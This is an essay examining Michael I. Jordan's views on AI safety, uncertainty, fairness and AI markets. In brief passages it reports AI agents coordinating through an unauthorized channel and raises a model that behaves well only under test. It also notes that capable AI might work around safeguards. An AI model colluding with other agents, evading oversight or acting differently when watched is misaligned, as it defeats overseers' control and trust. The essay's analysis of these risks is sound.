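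Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend, includes attempts to look inside neural networks. Jordan considers these attempts mostly unnecessary. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that he doesn't need to know why a person makes a choice as long as the person is "somewhat predictable", and that the same goes for a neural network. The interviewer brought up the story of a hen that expects food from the farmer every morning until the farmer breaks its neck. Past behavior was a poor guide because the hen didn't know what the farmer intended. An AI system's good record could mislead people in the same way, which is a good reason to look inside it.

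### Safety in the whole system

Jordan also argues that safety comes from what engineers build around a machine. He calls "AI safety" a buzzword, but he doesn't think safety is unimportant. When the interviewer said that autonomous software carried real risks, he replied that plane crashes were common when he was a child and are rare now, and he credited autopilots working with human pilots. Air traffic control, pilot training and accident investigation also deserve credit, and they are even better examples of safety built around a machine.

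Jordan also gave Machine Learning Street Talk the example of a bank that uses a neural network to decide on loans. He would add a second program that finds about 50 people whom the network treats as similar to a rejected applicant, and shows which of them got loans and how they differed. This would give the applicant some idea what to change, which a diagram of the network's internals would not.

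The airplane comparison leaves out Russell's main concern, because an autopilot doesn't try to get around the pilot. Safeguards are much harder to design when the machine may find ways past them. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had coordinated through an unauthorized channel. Good rules can contain a machine that sometimes makes mistakes, but they are less reliable against a capable one that works to defeat them, so whole-system safety and alignment are both needed.

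Existential risk also differs from Jordan's engineering examples because no one would be left to learn from human extinction. After planes crashed and chemical factories exploded, the survivors learned what to change. The best defense of his approach is that smaller failures will probably come first and show engineers what to fix. Whether that is enough depends on whether weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones, and on whether companies stop when they see the failures.

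### Distraction and discouragement

Many people share Jordan's last complaint independently of him. In a 2023 editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether such talk makes the public care less about present harms. They ran three preregistered experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 people split evenly between Britain and the United States in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with opening text, about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in how they were written.

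The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the change in the third could have been chance. In the third study, every group still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

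One result was consistent with Jordan's view. In the second study, the existential headlines lowered people's ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After adjustment for the number of tests, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The larger third study found no such drop. Hoes said in a University of Zurich news release that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" reducing alertness to present problems.

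The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and use it up on extinction. But participants read five headlines once, which is very different from years of news coverage, and the experiments didn't measure how funders spend money, what lawmakers put on their agendas or which problems researchers choose. Those effects should matter most to Jordan, because money and working hours are limited in a way that concern isn't. A grant for alignment can't also pay for a better medical data system, though it may come from a donor who would never have funded one.

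Extinction warnings may also have had too little effect to distract many people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argued that campaigns centered on existential risk had not produced sustained public mobilization. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and recommended talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. That supports Jordan's choice of subjects, at least as a way to get people involved.

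In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). On September 29, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

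None of this proves that the fear is correct. Voters can be wrong about a technology, and companies may sign voluntary commitments to avoid stricter laws. Even the accord's name is weak evidence, because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Jordan could fairly cite this as another example of the inflated vocabulary he dislikes. But internal safety teams and outside auditors are the kind of structure he wants around a machine. Officials and companies agreed to them while fear of AI was widespread, so at least in this case, the alarm didn't prevent practical work on safety.

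Jordan cites no survey of students or engineers to support his claim about young people, so it remains an impression. He also conflates two messages that would affect them differently. Hearing that superintelligence will soon do everything may well make someone give up, but hearing that AI is dangerous and nobody knows how to control it gives them a problem to work on. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading labs. That could weaken safety work inside those companies, but Bengio was advising people on where to work, and he assumed there was plenty left to do.

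## The problems he puts first: reliability, fairness and economic value

Jordan also thinks young engineers have plenty left to do, but he would have them work on different problems. He wants predictions with accurate error bars, systems that treat people fairly, and markets that pay people for the work and data that AI systems use. His best-known example of a failure involves a medical scan.

### A new scanner and an old study

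In his 2018 essay, Jordan described an ultrasound during his wife's pregnancy. A geneticist pointed to white spots around the fetus's heart and said they raised the risk of Down syndrome to 1 in 20. The couple could find out for certain through amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb with a needle, but this had roughly a 1-in-300 chance of killing the fetus.

Jordan traced the first number to a British study, about ten years old, that had used a scanner with a lower resolution than the hospital's. A sharper scanner shows more white spots, some of which are just noise in the image. When he told the geneticist, she realized that diagnoses had started rising when the new machines arrived. The couple declined the procedure, and the baby was healthy.

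The decision depended heavily on that old number. If the risk was 1 in 20, then 300 procedures would find 15 cases and cause about one death. If the spots were noise and the true risk was 1 in 1,000, the same 300 procedures would still cause about one death but would probably find no cases.

Jordan later told High Signal that, by his rough calculation, about 100 babies a day were dying this way. That looks far too high, because at one death per 300 procedures, 100 deaths a day would require 30,000 procedures, about one for every 12 births worldwide. His essay claimed only that a number of babies had died needlessly, which is enough for his argument.

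He concludes that every prediction should come with its provenance, a record of where, when and under what conditions the data were collected. An ordinary confidence interval would not have helped the geneticist, because it accounts for the limited number of patients in the British study but is valid only if later patients resemble them and get the same kind of scan. Banks already track where their records come from, and Jordan wants similar infrastructure for machine learning, so that error bars widen when data ages or equipment changes. He gives no general rule for how much they should widen. Knowing that the scanner had changed helped him only because he also understood how extra pixels affect an image.

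### Correcting a model with a few true answers

Jordan has done more than complain about bad error bars. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, including Jordan, showed how to draw reliable conclusions from a model that may be biased. The method needs a large set of cases for which only the model's predictions exist, and a small set for which researchers also know the true answers, or labels. To estimate an average, they compute:

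estimate = average prediction on the unlabeled cases + average of (true label − prediction) on the labeled cases

Suppose a model classifies 1,000,000 medical records and labels 60% of them positive. A researcher who treats the predictions as facts gets a 95% confidence interval of 59.9% to 60.1%, because a million cases leave almost no sampling error. Experts then label another 400 records from the same population and find that the model made 54 false positives and 14 false negatives on them. The correction is (14 − 54)/400, or −10 percentage points, so the estimate drops to 50%.

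Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 labeled records. The difference between label and prediction is −1 for 54 of them, +1 for 14 and 0 for the rest, which gives a standard deviation of 0.4. Dividing by the square root of 400 and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.9 points, so the new interval runs from about 46% to 54%. It is 40 times as wide as the first interval, which did not contain the true value.

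The biased model was still useful. A researcher who relied on the 400 labels alone would get an interval of about 45% to 55%, and would need about 625 labels to match the corrected interval. The advantage shrinks as the model gets worse, and in this example it would disappear if the model got about a quarter of the cases wrong.

Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that survey statisticians have long used this formula for averages. Their paper extends the idea to medians, regressions and other quantities without assuming anything about how the model works.

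They tested it on AlphaFold. Some regions of a protein never settle into a fixed shape, and biologists wanted to know whether cells chemically modify those regions more often than others. An earlier team had answered the question by treating AlphaFold's predictions as measurements. Angelopoulos and colleagues took 10,803 of that team's data points, kept the true labels for a random sample and hid the rest, and repeated this 100 times. The interval that relied on AlphaFold alone was far too narrow and greatly overstated the association. The corrected method needed 316 labels to establish an association, while the classical method, which ignores AlphaFold, needed 799.

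The savings were smaller in a study of gene expression, where the method needed 764 labels instead of 900. But trusting the model's predictions outright produced an interval that missed the true value in every application the researchers tried, including those on galaxies and deforestation. This is strong evidence for Jordan's view that a model can be very accurate overall and still mislead a scientist about a particular question.

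The guarantee holds only if the labeled cases come from the same population as the unlabeled ones, or differ from them in a way that researchers can correct for. Very small samples are also risky. *No Free Lunch* (2025) examined a variant that uses the same few labels both to tune the correction and to apply it, and found that its intervals contained the true value less often than classical ones.

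The method could have helped with the ultrasound. The hospital could have compared the white spots on its new scanner with outcomes at birth to get fresh labels without extra risk. But somebody would first have had to suspect that the old study no longer applied.

### Whether language models know what they don't know

In his 2025 paper, Jordan wrote that LLMs were "currently far from humans" at managing real-world uncertainty, such as judging whether information is out of date. He thought they would remain untrustworthy for high-stakes decisions until researchers made uncertainty a central concern.

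The leading models have since become very accurate on simple questions, but they are less consistent than their single-try scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The five best got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already failed, so it exaggerates how often models fail at simple tasks in general. It also measures consistency, and an inconsistent model might still warn the user that it is unsure.

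Calibration tests check for that warning. They compare a model's stated confidence with how often it is right, so a model with 90% confidence and half its answers right is off by 40 points. In May 2026 results for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions, GPT-5.4 Pro had 44% accuracy and a calibration error of 38%, while Claude Opus 4.7 had 36% accuracy and an error of 47%. Much weaker models in the same table had errors of nearly 80%, so calibration seems to improve as models do, but an error of 38% is still very poor. Newer models may do better, and questions this hard make almost anyone look overconfident.

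Elections are a more practical test, because voting rules change and old information can make someone lose their vote. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version.

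ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found a similar figure, with 12% of answers to general questions in English inaccurate or outdated enough to mislead voters. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of Election Day as November 4, a day late. The outdated answers have the same problem as the old ultrasound study, and better provenance would help.

None of these tests measured how well people would have done. The closest comparison is a study of the 2024 British general election by the UK's AI Security Institute. People who looked up political issues with chatbots learned about as much as people who used ordinary search engines. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time, and one expert said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students with a search engine did as well.

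Jordan's criticism of the models still holds, but his comparison with people looks doubtful. It depends on how good human judgment is, and a footnote in his paper sets aside the debate among psychologists about that. The ultrasound story doesn't support the comparison either, because the person who passed on a ten-year-old number without any caveat was a human expert. She had noticed the rise in diagnoses but hadn't worked out why.

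### Fairness without a formula

Jordan doesn't believe one number can show whether a system works well. In 2020 he told Omaar, in *5 Q's for Michael I. Jordan*, that accuracy, or any single measure such as "fairness", was "overly limiting". His example was a COVID antibody test. Suppose 200 people in a population of 10,000 have had the disease, and the test is right 95% of the time both for them and for everyone else. It will correctly flag 190 people and wrongly flag 490, so most positive results will be false.

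He has said less about what fairness should mean. In 2019 he favored equality of opportunity and wanted systems to respect each person's utilities, meaning what that person values and how much. In 2021 he asked that systems not "amplify inequities". An engineer couldn't build much from these statements, because Jordan doesn't specify which opportunities should be equal, how to measure them, or what to do when one person's preferences conflict with another's opportunities. The 2021 demand is also quite weak, because a bank that exactly reproduced its unfair past lending wouldn't be amplifying inequities.

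Jordan (2025) said in *Acceptance speech*, delivered when he accepted an award in June 2025, that fairness, bias and privacy are partly economic problems that involve tradeoffs. The mathematics supports him. Suppose two groups of borrowers repay at different rates, and a lender uses an imperfect score that means the same thing in both groups. The lender will usually reject good borrowers more often in one group. To remove that gap, the lender has to change what the score means or use different cutoffs for the two groups, and somebody has to decide which kind of unfairness is worse.

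Jordan would often let markets handle such choices. His 2025 paper describes a platform that gives people access to credit and sells their data to other companies. The platform can add random noise to the data to protect its users. More noise attracts users who care about privacy, but data buyers then pay less. If users can compare platforms and auditors can verify the noise, competition may produce a reasonable balance. In his speech, he argued that regulators should focus on such equilibria (the patterns behavior settles into once everyone has responded to everyone else) rather than on individual algorithms.

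But markets measure what people will pay, which depends on how much money they have. If drivers bid for space on Jordan's congested road, a rich traveler who is slightly late can outbid a cleaner who will lose her job if she arrives late again. The road then goes to the person who needs it less, even though everyone has acted on their own preferences. A designer could give everyone the same number of credits to spend on fast routes, but would have to make that decision about fairness outside the market.

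Jordan's statistical methods can help here, but only if researchers collect enough labels from each group. In his 2025 paper, he suggests using prediction-powered inference to correct a general model with local data. In the earlier example, if one patient in ten belongs to a minority, only about 40 of the 400 labels come from that group, and its margin of error is about 12 points instead of 4. An overall correction could also hide the problem entirely if the model overestimates for one group and underestimates for another.

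### Contracts for companies that know more than the regulator

Jordan's economic proposals start from information asymmetry, in which one party to a deal knows something relevant that the other doesn't. An airline, for example, can't tell which passengers would pay $1,000 for a seat, so it offers business and economy class at different prices. Passengers reveal something about themselves by choosing. Economists call such a menu of options a contract.

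*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to a regulator deciding which drugs may go on sale. It assumes that a company knows whether its drug works and the regulator doesn't. In its example, a trial costs $10 million and leads to approval 5% of the time for a useless drug and 80% of the time for a good one. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug can expect only $5 million back from a $10 million trial, so it doesn't run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company can expect $50 million and will run the trial.

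This makes approval weaker evidence that a drug works. If there are 20 useless drugs for every good one and all the companies run trials, 56% of the approved drugs will be useless. The statistics of the trial haven't changed, but the larger prize has attracted companies that know their drugs are useless. The regulator can deter them again by reducing the chance of approving a useless drug to 0.5%.

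More generally, that chance should be no higher than the cost of the trial divided by the profit from approval. The regulator can enforce this by offering a menu of licenses, each with a cap on profit. For a $10 million trial, one license could allow up to $1 billion in profit after a result that a useless drug would produce 1% of the time. Another could allow up to $100 million after a result that such a drug would produce 10% of the time. Under either license, a company with a useless drug can expect to earn at most the $10 million it spent. A company with a good drug for a small market will choose the easier test, and one with a potential blockbuster will choose the harder one. The company agrees to the terms before it collects any data, as *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) explains, so it can't pick the license that suits its results.

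Statisticians call the evidence in these licenses an e-value, a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the product doesn't work. If a license is worth the e-value times the cost of the trial, a company that knows its product doesn't work can't expect to profit. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that an ordinary significance test offers no such protection against a company that knows it is selling a placebo.

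Bates and colleagues also looked at simplified versions of American drug rules, assuming that trials cost $50 million in total. Requiring two successful trials would deter a company from testing a placebo worth $10 billion if approved. If the placebo were worth $100 billion, the company could expect to gain about $13 million. Under a looser rule that accepts one success out of two trials, even the $10 billion placebo would bring an expected profit of $444 million.

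In 2025 Jordan proposed a similar system for self-driving cars, whose makers know things about their vehicles that a regulator doesn't. This is probably his most useful idea for AI policy, because it gives regulators a concrete reason to demand stronger evidence as a product becomes more valuable and doesn't require anyone to define intelligence.

### Musicians, brands and jobs

Jordan sits on the board of United Masters, a music company that runs a market with three sides. Most streaming services connect musicians with listeners, who pay little or nothing for each song. United Masters adds brands, such as the National Basketball Association, that want to reach those listeners. When a brand needs music for a video, a machine-learning system suggests a song that fits the brand's image, and the brand pays the musician when it uses the song. Other brands can see how the audience reacts and approach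 the same musician.

In his 2025 paper, Jordan says the company has signed more than 1.5 million musicians and describes it as a collectivist AI system that has created jobs. He told High Signal that the number was 3 million, and that some tens of thousands were making something like a salary. Even if 50,000 musicians earn a living this way, that is only about 3% of the smaller total. Some of that money might otherwise have gone to other musicians, since in Jordan's example a brand hires an unknown artist instead of a star. An independent study of musicians' incomes before and after they joined would be much better evidence than an estimate from Jordan, who is a board member.

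AI-generated music could undermine the arrangement. The streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks make up only 1% to 3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent. The low share fits Jordan's belief that people mostly want music by other people, though Deezer also keeps such tracks out of its recommendations. But a brand that needs background music for a clip may not care who wrote it. Jordan warns that streaming platforms have a strong incentive to replace musicians with AI. The brands that pay United Masters' musicians have the same incentive.

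The wider job figures are much larger than any he can cite. A study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that America has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). The gap comes from people companies never hired, and the researchers consider AI only a possible cause. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Goldman also estimated that construction linked to data centers had 319,000 more jobs than its trend would predict, so the spending Jordan attacks has probably created more jobs so far than the markets he recommends.

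These figures show how far his markets would have to grow. They don't show that the markets can't create jobs, because hardly anyone has built them. Fans also often care who made a song, which gives music an advantage over accounting and customer service, where few people care who does the work.

### Markets and the dangers he sets aside

Market design could reduce some of the larger dangers that Jordan dismisses. If a company had to pay for a long safety trial that a dangerous model had little chance of passing, it would have less reason to claim that such a model was safe. In his 2025 paper, Jordan also expects auditors and insurers to have roles in AI markets. An insurer that charged more for risky models would give developers a reason to make them safer before anything went wrong.

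But a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, while the developer's own expected loss is at most $100 million. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap only as far as the insurers could pay, and nobody could collect after human extinction. A regulator would have to stop the most dangerous models before release.

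Contracts could help with that decision, but Bates and colleagues assume that the company knows the quality of its product. A drug company that sells a placebo knows what is in the pill, but an AI developer may sincerely believe that a dangerous model is safe, and the contract won't discourage such a developer. The regulator's test would then have to catch the danger by itself, which it couldn't do if the model behaved well only during the test. Finding out whether models do that is a problem for alignment researchers, including those who look inside neural networks, whose work Jordan considers mostly unnecessary.
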